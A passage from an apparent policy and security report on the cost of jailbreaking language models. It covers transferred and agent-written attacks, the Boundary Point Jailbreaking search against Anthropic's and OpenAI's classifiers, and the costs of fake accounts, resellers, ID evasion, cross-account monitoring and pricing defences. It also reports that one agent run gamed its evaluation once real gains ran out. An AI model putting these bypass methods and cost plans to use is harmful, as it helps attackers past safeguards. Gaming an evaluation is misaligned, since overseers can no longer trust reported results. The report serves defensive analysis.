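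The transferred attacks levelled off at 15% success, while a direct GCG attack on a model of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded on 73% of requests. On average, the transferred attacks gained nearly four times as much success per unit of computation, but more computation stopped helping once they levelled off. The comparison is loose because the two targets were different models. The paper also describes the stand-in inconsistently, as an 8-billion-parameter model in the method and a 0.5-billion-parameter model in the results caption, which is a 16-fold difference in the computation needed for a search.

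The target was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model used as a stand-in for a closed one. It had no safeguard classifiers and was far less capable than a flagship model, so the result doesn't show how successful such attacks could be against a current flagship.

How well a jailbreak transfers also seems to depend on which model is stronger. Xu and colleagues built attacks on four models, including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, and tried them on three open-weight models. Several attacks, including PAIR, worked more often on the new target than on the original model. Xu and colleagues think this probably happens when the original model is more capable or has better safety training. An attacker who prepares on a cheap model and then attacks a flagship is working in the opposite, harder direction. The finding is worse for developers of weaker models, since a jailbreak that someone paid to find on a strong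 model may work on theirs for the price of a query.

### Agents that devise attack algorithms

A model can also improve the search method itself. *Claudini* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms. An agent started with more than 30 published methods and their results. In each round, it proposed a variant, wrote the code, tested it within a fixed computing budget and used the result to plan the next variant. It usually did this for about 100 rounds.

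The first experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safeguard classifier from OpenAI. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agent had not seen, the best published method got past the classifier 47.5% of the time. Two separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that reached 75% and 80%.

The second experiment tested whether such algorithms also work on other models. The agents developed them on three models with about 7 billion parameters, using a task unrelated to harmful requests. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The target was a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The best agent-written algorithms succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after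 automatic tuning.

The algorithm carried over to the 70-billion-parameter model, but the researchers still had to run it there, with full access to the model's weights, to produce an attack. This doesn't show that small models can break a closed flagship model. The result matters most to anyone who protects a product with a classifier that attackers can download and study.

The budget for each attack on the classifier was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. If a rented chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, one attack would take about 17 minutes and cost 83 cents, and all 40 would cost about $33. The attacker pays for hardware to run these attacks, so token prices affect only the agent's work on the algorithm. That work is a one-off expense, much like the search for a universal jailbreak, and the researchers have published the algorithms.

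The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas. Without the library of published methods, Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse, even with internet access. In one run it ran out of real improvements and began to game the evaluation, which lowered its measured error without making the attack work better on new requests. The researchers still consider their results a lower bound on what such agents can do, partly because their setup made the agents run a full attack to test each idea.

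### What the open-weight lag implies

Attackers have good reason to prefer open-weight models, since no provider monitors their use. How well these models attack depends on how far they trail the frontier. In the *Claudini* experiments, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, produced an attack algorithm about as good as Claude Opus 4.6's and better than GPT-5.5's. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.1, failed to beat the best tuned older method, so the result depends heavily on the model. Writing attack algorithms is also a different skill from persuading a target model to comply.

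If the lag is short, the capability gap between the best free attacker and the newest flagship stays small. For an open-weight attacker that scores 85% and a new flagship that scores 88%, the median line from Panfilov and colleagues predicts 23% success within 25 attempts, not far below the 31% for equal models. The same attacker would succeed on 45% of requests against an older model still in service that scores 80%. When the next open-weight model reaches 88%, the success rate against the older model rises to 56%, even though the older model and its price haven't changed.

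These figures assume that the targets have typical safeguards, but safeguards vary widely, as the early Llama models and Claude 4 Sonnet show. The figures also apply only to attacks like those in the study, against models without the full set of classifiers and account reviews that now protects flagship models. Still, any model that stays on sale while attackers improve is likely to become easier to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model comes out.

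## Rate limits, bans and monitoring across accounts

The cost estimates so far are for an attacker who can send as many queries as they can pay for. But a provider can limit how many queries each account sends, close accounts that trigger too many alarms, ask for identity documents, and look for searches spread across many accounts. Against the best-defended systems, getting past these measures can cost more than the tokens.

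### A $330 search with 660,000 queries

The clearest example is Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), the adaptive method that FAR.AI left out of its test. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, ran it for the UK AI Security Institute against two systems that screen for biological misuse: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which then guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Each query revealed only whether the classifier had flagged it.

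| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Total cost of queries | $330 | $210 |
| Cost per query | 0.05 cents | 0.026 cents |
| Average score on harmful biology questions, without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% (68% with follow-up prompting) | 75.6% |

The scores measure how much of the expected technical detail the non-empty replies contained. The questions differed from those used in the search, so the jailbreaks were universal. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded against these systems.

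People had found the same kind of defence very hard to break. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an earlier version of its classifiers, and participants spent about 3,700 hours and found one. At $100 an hour, that work would cost $370,000, over a thousand times the cost of BPJ's queries.

Stronger classifiers did make the search longer. BPJ needed only 25,000 to 30,000 queries against a simple classifier that the researchers built by prompting a small model. But at 0.05 cents each, even 660,000 queries cost only $330. The same number of flagship tries at the earlier example price of 4.8 cents would cost $31,680. BPJ's queries probably cost so little because the search needs only the classifier's verdict, not a long answer.

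The $330 excludes most of an outsider's costs. BPJ took months of research. Three months of one specialist's time, at 160 hours a month and $100 an hour, would cost $48,000, although later searches could reuse the work. The published paper doesn't remove this expense, because important details were withheld. Davies and colleagues watched experienced engineers try to implement the method from the paper and concluded that the engineers would need to do substantial further research. The attack also relied on a human-written jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals, since BPJ defeated only the classifiers.

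Davies and colleagues ran BPJ from accounts that were exempt from bans. The search triggered many flags, and the researchers expect that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. They think a provider is unlikely to stop BPJ by judging one interaction at a time, and recommend adding batch-level monitoring, which examines many queries together.

### What the accounts would cost

Suppose the classifiers flag half of the 660,000 queries and the provider closes an account after 100 flags. The search then triggers 330,000 flags and uses up 3,300 accounts. At $5 each, they cost $16,500, fifty times the token bill. In general:

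cost = *Q* × (*p* + *f* × *c* / *k*)

*Q* is the number of queries, *p* is the token cost per query, *f* is the share of queries that the classifiers flag, *k* is the number of flags that closes an account, and *c* is the price of a new account. With these assumptions, each query costs 0.05 cents in tokens and 2.5 cents in accounts.

Real account prices vary widely. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to verify a fake account by text message. The table uses the index's average prices for the year to July 2025 in the example. The last column shows the cost if the provider closes accounts after 10 flags instead of 100.

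| Country | Price per verification | 3,300 accounts (100 flags each) | 33,000 accounts (10 flags each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $264 | $2,640 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $330 | $3,300 |
| United States | $0.26 | $858 | $8,580 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $10,692 | $106,920 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $16,269 | $162,690 |

At the British price, the accounts cost exactly as much as the tokens. So the original figure of $5 per account is far too high if the account needs only a British or American phone number, but about right if it needs a Japanese one.

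These prices are best read as a minimum. They cover social media, shopping and other online platforms, not AI providers specifically, and they include a phone check but not a payment card or an identity document. Verification also often fails. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. A buyer who pays the American price for every attempt, including failures, would spend about $4,100 on 3,300 working accounts with the first vendor and at most about $950 with the second.

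Accounts cost more than tokens when *c* is greater than *p* × *k* / *f*. That threshold is 10 cents per account for BPJ's queries against Anthropic's classifiers, and $9.60 for a search that costs 4.8 cents per try. Account bans therefore add the most to costs, relative to token spending, in long searches of very cheap queries.

Account prices also determine how much an attacker gains from cheaper inference. If token prices fell tenfold, BPJ's token bill would drop from $330 to $33. With $5 accounts, the total would fall by less than 2%, from $16,830 to $16,533. With accounts at the American price, it would fall by a quarter, from $1,188 to $891.

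### Rate limits and bans

A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens an account can use in a given period, such as a minute or a day. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 660 days to send BPJ's 660,000 queries. But this limit would hardly affect an attacker who already has to replace banned accounts. In the example, the provider closes each account after 200 queries, so the attacker needs 3,300 accounts, which together could send all the queries in a day. An adaptive search would take longer because it can't send all its queries at once.

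Rate limits also apply equally to harmful and harmless queries. A company running a customer service program may send thousands of similar requests a day, and a limit strict enough to hold back a jailbreak search could make the provider's service useless to it. A provider could raise the limit for customers it knows well, but it would first have to find out who they are.

Bans are more selective because they depend on flags, but classifiers make mistakes that add up for heavy users. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, found that a classifier judging each query separately wrongly blocked 0.35% of real users' prompts. At that rate, a developer who sends 10,000 harmless queries a day would reach 100 flags on the third day, while someone who sends 20 a day would take almost four years.

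A rule based on the share of queries flagged treats these two customers more fairly and catches the attacker sooner. Suppose the provider closes any new account that gets five flags within its first 20 queries. If errors are independent, an honest user whose queries are wrongly flagged 0.35% of the time has about a 1 in 120 million chance of losing the account. An attacker with half of their queries flagged would lose over 99% of accounts, after about ten queries on average. The search would need roughly 66,000 accounts, which would cost about $17,000 at the American phone-verification price or $330,000 at $5 each.

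The errors are correlated, though, because a virologist or a security tester asks many legitimate questions that resemble harmful ones. If the classifier flags 20% of a virologist's questions, the same rule has a 37% chance of closing the account. The people most likely to lose access are therefore some of those with the best reasons to ask. A provider can reduce this harm by reviewing accounts before closing them or approving such customers in advance.

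### How many accounts a funded actor can get

Some organisations have run more than 3,300 accounts. The best evidence comes from distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic, which doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, accuses several Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's replies for training.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. One proxy network, a service that resells access to models, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

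The campaigns then grew. According to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. It also gave figures that indicate how much traffic each account carried:

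| Company | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

Alibaba's accounts came from two main pools. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. The first pool alone was larger than the 3,300 accounts in the BPJ example. At the rate of Alibaba's busiest day, 660,000 queries would take a little over five hours.

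However, these accounts probably lasted longer than they would in a jailbreak search. Zhipu's 273 accounts averaged about 2,800 exchanges each, compared with 200 in the example, and together made more exchanges than BPJ's whole search against Anthropic's classifiers. Distillation requests can look like ordinary work, and Anthropic identified the campaigns partly by the volume and repetition of these requests. A search that sends harmful biology requests would trigger flags from the start. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that a company can obtain thousands of accounts, but weaker evidence that it could keep them while searching for a jailbreak.

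One lab ran something close to an automated jailbreak search. It sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for revealing reasoning that Anthropic normally hides. Nearly all failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. At 4.8 cents a try, 12,000 tries would cost $576. The lab could spread that cost over the whole campaign, much as an attacker does with a universal jailbreak.

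Using more accounts did not always overcome a model's safeguards. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable but gave up after the model's safeguards made the attacks less effective. Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

A lone attacker has much less money than these companies but can buy access from the same kind of reseller. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found discounts of 70% to 90% from sellers who rely on fake sign-ups or hijacked accounts. One reseller Okta investigated charges 5% to 15% of the official price per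 token and attributes its low prices to bonus credits on the accounts it buys.

At 5% to 15% of the official price, BPJ's $330 token bill would be between $16.50 and $49.50. But the attacker's flagged queries would get the reseller's accounts banned and interrupt service for its other customers. A reseller that noticed would have good reason to drop the attacker or charge much more, so the discounted price may not hold for a search that keeps losing accounts.

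### Identity checks

Identity checks can make each account harder to replace, because the attacker needs another identity document, and often another person's face, as well as another phone number. Anthropic doesn't require these checks of everyone, but says it can ask for verification when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it identified as the routes fraudulent accounts exploited most often.

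Limiting identity checks to suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but mistakes can harm those who are checked. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they had lost access after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Even customers who pass have to provide sensitive personal data to keep using a service they already pay for.

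Sellers have adapted to the checks. A Russian news report on Claude's passport checks, *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), describes a trade in synthetic documents and stand-in account holders. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that the resale network includes account farms and may exploit people who provide biometric data. Research by Qian, reported by Tom's Hardware, suggests that each new control has created a market for evading it and has not reduced unauthorised access overall.

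Despite Qian's finding, the checks can still hinder jailbreak searches. A check that fails to reduce resale can still raise the price of an account, which matters to an attacker who needs thousands of them. The phone-verification market offers some evidence. Verification costs 12 times as much in Australia as in the United States and 19 times as much in Japan, and the Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices to photo ID rules and the cost of SIM cards. The index can't separate the two causes, and an attacker may be able to register in a cheaper country unless the provider restricts where accounts come from.

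If an identity check raised the price of an account to $50, the 3,300 accounts in the example would cost $165,000. That would probably be too expensive for a lone attacker but not for a state. The check would do much less against a short search. Someone who needs 1,000 queries and loses an account every 200 would pay $250 for five accounts.

### Monitoring across accounts

Rate limits, bans and identity checks restrict individual accounts, so an attacker can respond by getting more accounts. Stateful monitoring judges a query together with earlier ones, possibly from other accounts. Suppose a monitor recognises that thousands of accounts are running one search and stops the search after 1,000 flags in total. If half the queries raise flags, BPJ ends after about 2,000 queries, or 0.3% of the number it needed, and the attacker can't continue simply by buying more accounts.

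Providers can recognise a search by linking the accounts that run it. Anthropic found DeepSeek's campaign partly through shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against them together instead of banning them one by one. Linking accounts is harder when a proxy network mixes a campaign with unrelated customers' requests, or spreads its traffic between Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud providers.

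A provider can also compare queries. The defence that Sabolić and colleagues tested in November 2026 uses no account information. It runs one classifier on each query separately, as an ordinary defence does, but also groups queries with similar meanings, whoever sent them. Once a group has five members, the system runs a second classifier on a sample to check whether the group as a whole looks like an attack. If it does, the system blocks every later query that falls into the group. The search then gets the same answer every time, which gives it no way to identify improvements.

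The researchers tried to find jailbreaks for 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, allowing up to 250,000 queries per request for BPJ and 9,600 for PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the prompt. They counted an attempt as successful if the defence let the harmful request through, and did not check whether a model would have answered it. They measured false positives on prompts from public collections of real conversations.

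| | Each query judged separately | With grouping of similar queries |
|---|---|---|
| BPJ, unmodified | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR, unmodified | 80% | 9% |
| Harmless queries blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

Grouping stopped BPJ completely because the second classifier recognised its groups within a few queries on every request. However, attacks that the researchers adapted to this defence still succeeded, in some cases on every request. The defence therefore protects against someone who runs a published attack unchanged, but not reliably against someone with the skill to modify it.

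Blocking ten times as many harmless queries is also a serious drawback. A service that receives 10 million of them a day would block 350,000 instead of 35,000. Honest users often ask similar things, and once the system blocks a group of queries, it refuses everyone whose query falls into it. Sabolić and colleagues suggest that better instructions for the second classifier could lower the error rate, but they did not test this or measure the running cost.

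False positives matter less if a match leads to a review instead of an automatic block. Before acting, a provider could combine a suspicious group of queries with other evidence, such as shared payment details or a high share of flags. This would give an attacker more time, but if a search that needed 660,000 queries ran at a steady pace for two days, a one-hour review would still stop it about 2% of the way through.

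The order of the queries may also help distinguish a search from honest repetition. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, studied attacks on image classifiers, where defenders have used stateful detection for longer. They point out that frames from a surveillance camera can look as alike as an attacker's queries, but an attacker chooses each query based on earlier results, so the classifier's scores are correlated over time. By checking for this correlation as well as similarity, they detected all the attacks they tested with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier method. An adaptive jailbreak search also learns from earlier results, so a similar check might work for language models, but Lee and colleagues tested only images.

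A provider's monitoring can't detect a search that an attacker runs on an open-weight stand-in, although the earlier transfer experiments suggest that the resulting prompts often fail on a stronger model. Monitoring across accounts has the best chance of catching searches like BPJ, which needed hundreds of thousands of queries because it learned directly from the classifiers it targeted.

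## Pricing as a safety lever

Providers set their own prices, so in principle they could charge more to offset the falling cost of inference. Whether this would deter attackers depends on what they hope to gain and what alternatives they have.

### The break-even rule

An attack carried out for money is worth running if its expected value exceeds its cost. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply this rule to cybercrime with a simple model. An exploit is a way of using a software flaw to break into a system, and the value of an attack is:

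value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

The cost of developing an exploit is mostly fixed, so criminals usually aim one generic attack at as many people as possible. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to reduce this fixed cost, which would make less popular software worth attacking. Models can also tailor an attack to each victim, which would raise the profit per exploit.

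They tested the second idea on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords and cost $1.50 to run. A language model found about twice as many, with fewer false alarms, but the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. They estimate that the extra spending pays off if a stolen password is worth more than 40 cents, a threshold that falls as inference prices fall.

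The same reasoning applies to a universal jailbreak:

profit = *N* × (*r* − *u*) − *S*

*S* is the cost of the search, *N* is the number of uses before the provider fixes the jailbreak, *r* is the average return per use, and *u* is the token cost per use. A general price rise increases both *S* and *u*. The table shows how many uses an attacker needs to break even, starting from FAR.AI's estimate of $102 for a chemical-domain jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and the 5 cents per use from the earlier example.

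| Return per use | Current price | 10 times the price | 139 times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 108 | 2,040 | never |
| $10 | 11 | 108 | 4,649 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 2 | 15 |

Higher prices therefore work best against abuse that earns little per use and depends on volume. They barely affect attackers with large returns. *Failure got cheap*, Vauda's blog post applying Carlini and colleagues' model to 2026, notes that one buyer of exploits offers up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone. A $14,200 search would cost 0.2% of that.

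The rule fits ideological attackers badly because they have no financial return to compare with the cost. Carlini and colleagues limit their model to criminals who want money, and leave out attacks driven by curiosity, ideology, disruption or espionage. An ideological attacker is limited mainly by budget. A group with $5,000 can pay for a search at $102 or $4,900, so a price rise from one to the other might not deter it. At $14,200, it would need more money, more skill or a different model.

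Vauda cites an estimate that North Korea stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. With that much money, it could afford any price that ordinary customers would accept.

### The debate over charging for email

Computer scientists have discussed pricing as a defence against abuse since the early days of spam. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) argued that charging senders the real cost of email, plus a profit for the provider, would be too little to deter junk mail. They also didn't want friends to be charged the price of a stamp for each message, so they proposed that senders do some computation for each message instead.

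Before sending a message, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle based on the text, the recipient and the time. Solving it might take ten seconds, while checking the answer would take a hundredth of a second. The puzzle would be different for each recipient, so a bulk mailer couldn't reuse an answer. At ten seconds each, one computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day.

Dwork and Naor planned exceptions from the start. A central authority would hold a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles and use it to process approved bulk mail for a fee. Recipients could also exempt people they knew.

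Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be if every email needed one. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want another $1 in profit. If advertisers paid 0.1 cents per message, as they once had, the spammer would need to send 2,000 messages a day to cover both. Each puzzle would have to take 43.2 seconds to keep a machine to that limit.

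The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, apart from mailing lists, which is far below a limit of 2,000. But spammers could buy machines that solved the puzzles four times as fast as some honest users' machines. Limiting spammers to 2,000 emails a day would then limit those users to about 500, or roughly eight times the average.

Spammers could also hijack computers and pay nothing for the computation. If they controlled a million machines, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a limit of 250 messages per machine per day, about four times the average.

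Laurie and Clayton then checked these limits against the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The daily limits would have blocked some legitimate email from between 0.6% and 1.6% of customers. Equivalent hourly limits would have affected between 5% and 13%, because many people sent their messages in short bursts. Laurie and Clayton concluded that such a scheme could work only if spammers had to do many orders of magnitude more work than honest senders.

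Uniform pricing is even less suited to deterring jailbreak searches than spam. A spammer sends far more email than most people, but someone searching for a jailbreak may spend far less than an ordinary business customer. According to xAI's *Rate Limits*, the company sorts API customers into tiers by their total spending since January 2026, with thresholds of $50, $250, $1,000 and $5,000. A customer in the $5,000 tier has spent at least 49 times the cost of a $102 search.

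### A 139-fold price rise

FAR.AI's estimated cost rises in proportion to the price per attempt. For the two models it failed to break, the lower bound was $14,200. To raise Grok 4.5's chemical-domain estimate from $102 to that level through price alone, the provider would have to charge every customer about 139 times as much.

xAI's *Pricing* lists Grok 4.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The new prices would be $278 and $834. A try with 1,000 tokens in each direction would rise from 0.8 cents to $1.11, about 23 times the price of the same try on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A company that spends $1,000 a month would have to pay $139,000 for the same service, and would almost certainly switch to another provider.

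Attackers would also switch models. FAR.AI estimated that a chemical-domain jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost $307, so an attacker who could use either model would choose Gemini once Grok's price had tripled. Any further increase would cost Grok's customers more without protecting anyone from that attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the same point about safeguards, arguing that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest frontier model the attacker can access. Providers could avoid this problem by raising prices together, but an agreement to do so would probably violate competition law.

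Even if every provider charged more, an attacker could run an open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which supplied the expected answers in FAR.AI's test, were brittle on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

A skilled attacker would also pay much less than $14,200. FAR.AI's expert had a 12-fold advantage on Grok 4.5, and if that holds in the chemical domain, an expert's search would cost about $1,200.

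The protection would also fade over time. If the price of a fixed level of performance keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year, another model will offer Grok 4.5's capabilities for 1/139 of the raised price within two to three years.

A price rise could also improve a model's safety rating without any change to its safeguards. Timm and colleagues rate safeguards as weak if a universal jailbreak costs less than $500 and strong if it costs more than $5,000. If Grok 4.5's price rose 50-fold, its chemical-domain rating would go from weak to strong.

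### Ending free access

Two companies have said they ended free access to a feature to reduce abuse, but the features produced voices and images, not text. ElevenLabs acted after people used its voice-cloning tool to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. It stopped free users from creating custom voices, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023). The company blamed "free anonymous accounts", according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*. In a statement that TweakTown quotes, ElevenLabs said payment details would make users less anonymous and force them to think twice, but would not always prevent abuse.

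The fee itself was probably a minor obstacle. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, found that paid voice-cloning services rarely cost more than $5 a month. In January 2024, someone used ElevenLabs' technology to imitate President Biden urging people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Fortune (2024) reported that ElevenLabs traced the recording and suspended its creator's account. Tracing lets a company act against a user, but only after the harm has begun.

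The second case is Grok's image tool. In January 2026, users of the social network X were using it to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) cites a researcher's estimate of 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour. xAI then limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The company called this an "extra layer of protection", according to LexisNexis' *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

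Critics told Nolan that abusers could give false details or use temporary payment methods. One woman whose photos users had altered said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, a status that came with a paid subscription. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change turned creating unlawful images into a "premium service". TechSpot (2026) noted that anyone could still generate images for free in the separate Grok app.

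Within a week, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that the measures also applied to paying subscribers.

Both companies justified the change mainly by saying that it would make users easier to identify. No major developer of language models appears to have said publicly that it sets token prices, or limits free access to a text model, to deter jailbreaking. Ending free access to text models would mostly affect people who can't afford a subscription, including students and users in poorer countries. It would do little against an automated search through a paid API.

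### Charging only suspicious activity

A provider could spare most honest customers by charging extra only where it suspects abuse. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, a response to Laurie and Clayton, proposed a similar scheme for email, in which only senders flagged by a spam filter had to do extra computation. Laurie and Clayton had already warned that schemes with such exceptions would be complex and fragile.

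xAI has a charge of this kind. Its price list includes a fee of 5 cents for each request that its system blocks before the model generates anything, at least in one version of its API. The list gives no reason for the fee. With 1,000 tokens in each direction, a request to Grok 4.5 costs 0.8 cents if the model answers it, so a blocked request costs about six times as much.

Another option is a refundable deposit, which a customer loses if the provider closes the account for abuse. The table compares a $20 deposit with xAI's fee. In this comparison, the provider closes an account after 100 flags, as assumed earlier, and everyone who loses an account opens another. The two honest customers each send 20 requests a day for a year. The table leaves out the cost of tokens and of the accounts themselves.

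| | $20 deposit, lost when an account closes | 5 cents per blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| Search with 660,000 queries, half of them blocked | $66,000 | $16,500 |
| Search with 1,000 queries, half of them blocked | $100 | $25 |
| Ordinary customer, 0.35% wrongly blocked | $0 | $1.28 |
| Virologist, 20% wrongly blocked | $280 | $73 |

Either charge would raise the price of a search as long as BPJ's far above its $330 token bill, while adding almost nothing to the ordinary customer's bill. But the virologist would pay nearly three times as much as someone who runs a short search. A provider could exempt approved researchers, as Dwork and Naor planned to do for approved bulk mail. An attacker who uses a stolen card or a hijacked account would avoid both charges because someone else would be billed.

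The fee also adds no cost when the provider fails to detect the request. When Timm and colleagues sent harmful requests to Grok 4.5 without a jailbreak, its system blocked 39% of the chemical ones before generation but none of those about explosives or cyberattacks. If it blocked the same shares of jailbreak attempts, the fee would not change the cost of a search about explosives or cyberattacks, but it would roughly triple the cost of a chemical search, from $102 to about $310, assuming an attempt otherwise costs 0.8 cents. The increase would be smaller with longer replies or hidden reasoning, because tokens would make up more of the cost.

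xAI's spending tiers resemble a deposit in one respect, because a customer who loses an account presumably also loses the higher rate limits that came with it. But even a new account can send Grok 4.5 up to 150 requests a second, or about 7,200 a minute. At that rate, BPJ's 660,000 queries would take about an hour and a half, so an attacker has little reason to spend $5,000 on a higher tier.

A surcharge on flagged accounts would be gentler than a ban, since a customer flagged by mistake could keep working at a higher price. For the same reason, it would deter attackers less. If a flagged account had to pay the 139-fold price of $1.11 per try, an attacker could instead open a new account for 26 cents, the average price of an American phone verification. A surcharge can't cost an attacker more than a ban would, because the attacker can replace the account in either case.

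A surcharge also gives the provider a financial reason to tolerate false alarms and lets it keep selling to people it suspects of seeking dangerous help. The British government made a similar complaint about Grok's images. For serious risks such as biological weapons, a provider suspicious enough to charge 139 times the normal price should probably block the request.

### Restricting the most capable models

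Providers can also limit who may use a model. According to Vauda, Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model's capabilities too dangerous for public release. It gave access to a limited set of organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing and subsidised their use with $100 million in credits. Others could not buy access at any price.

Limiting access to approved organisations avoids the main weakness of a price rise, because a rich attacker can't get access by paying more. An attacker would have to pass the approval process, steal access from an approved organisation or use another model. The limit mostly harms legitimate users without approval, especially small companies and independent researchers who might have used the model to find flaws in their own software.

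Some attackers will turn to open-weight models instead. Vauda describes safeguards prompting the same switch at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. While Hugging Face was investigating a break-in in July 2026, the safeguards on Claude models blocked its analysis of the attack, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. An attacker who can't get access to a restricted model can do the same.

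How much an attacker loses by switching depends on the task. Vauda cites a July test by British and American government institutes in which models attempted a simulated 32-step network attack. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for American frontier models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. On a separate test of the most serious kind of exploit, Kimi K3 failed all 41 attempts, while frontier models succeeded in 20 of 41.

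The gap had narrowed by August, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would release the weights. The model scored 84.5 on a benchmark for finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8 scored by Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On a benchmark for exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4, about twenty points behind Mythos 5. Restricting Mythos 5 therefore does little to stop attackers who only need to find flaws, and it will stop hindering those who need working exploits once open-weight models catch up.

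## What cheaper inference gives defenders

Providers also benefit when inference gets cheaper, because many of their safeguards are language models. But an attacker pays for a search once, while a provider has to pay to check every user's queries, and nearly all users are honest.

Suppose a provider handles a billion queries a day at an average cost of $0.001 each, or $1 million a day. A safeguard that adds 1% costs $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That $10,000 would pay for the queries in 30 searches like the one that used Boundary Point Jailbreaking, at $330 each. If one query in a million comes from an attacker, the provider spends $10 on the safeguard for every attacking query.

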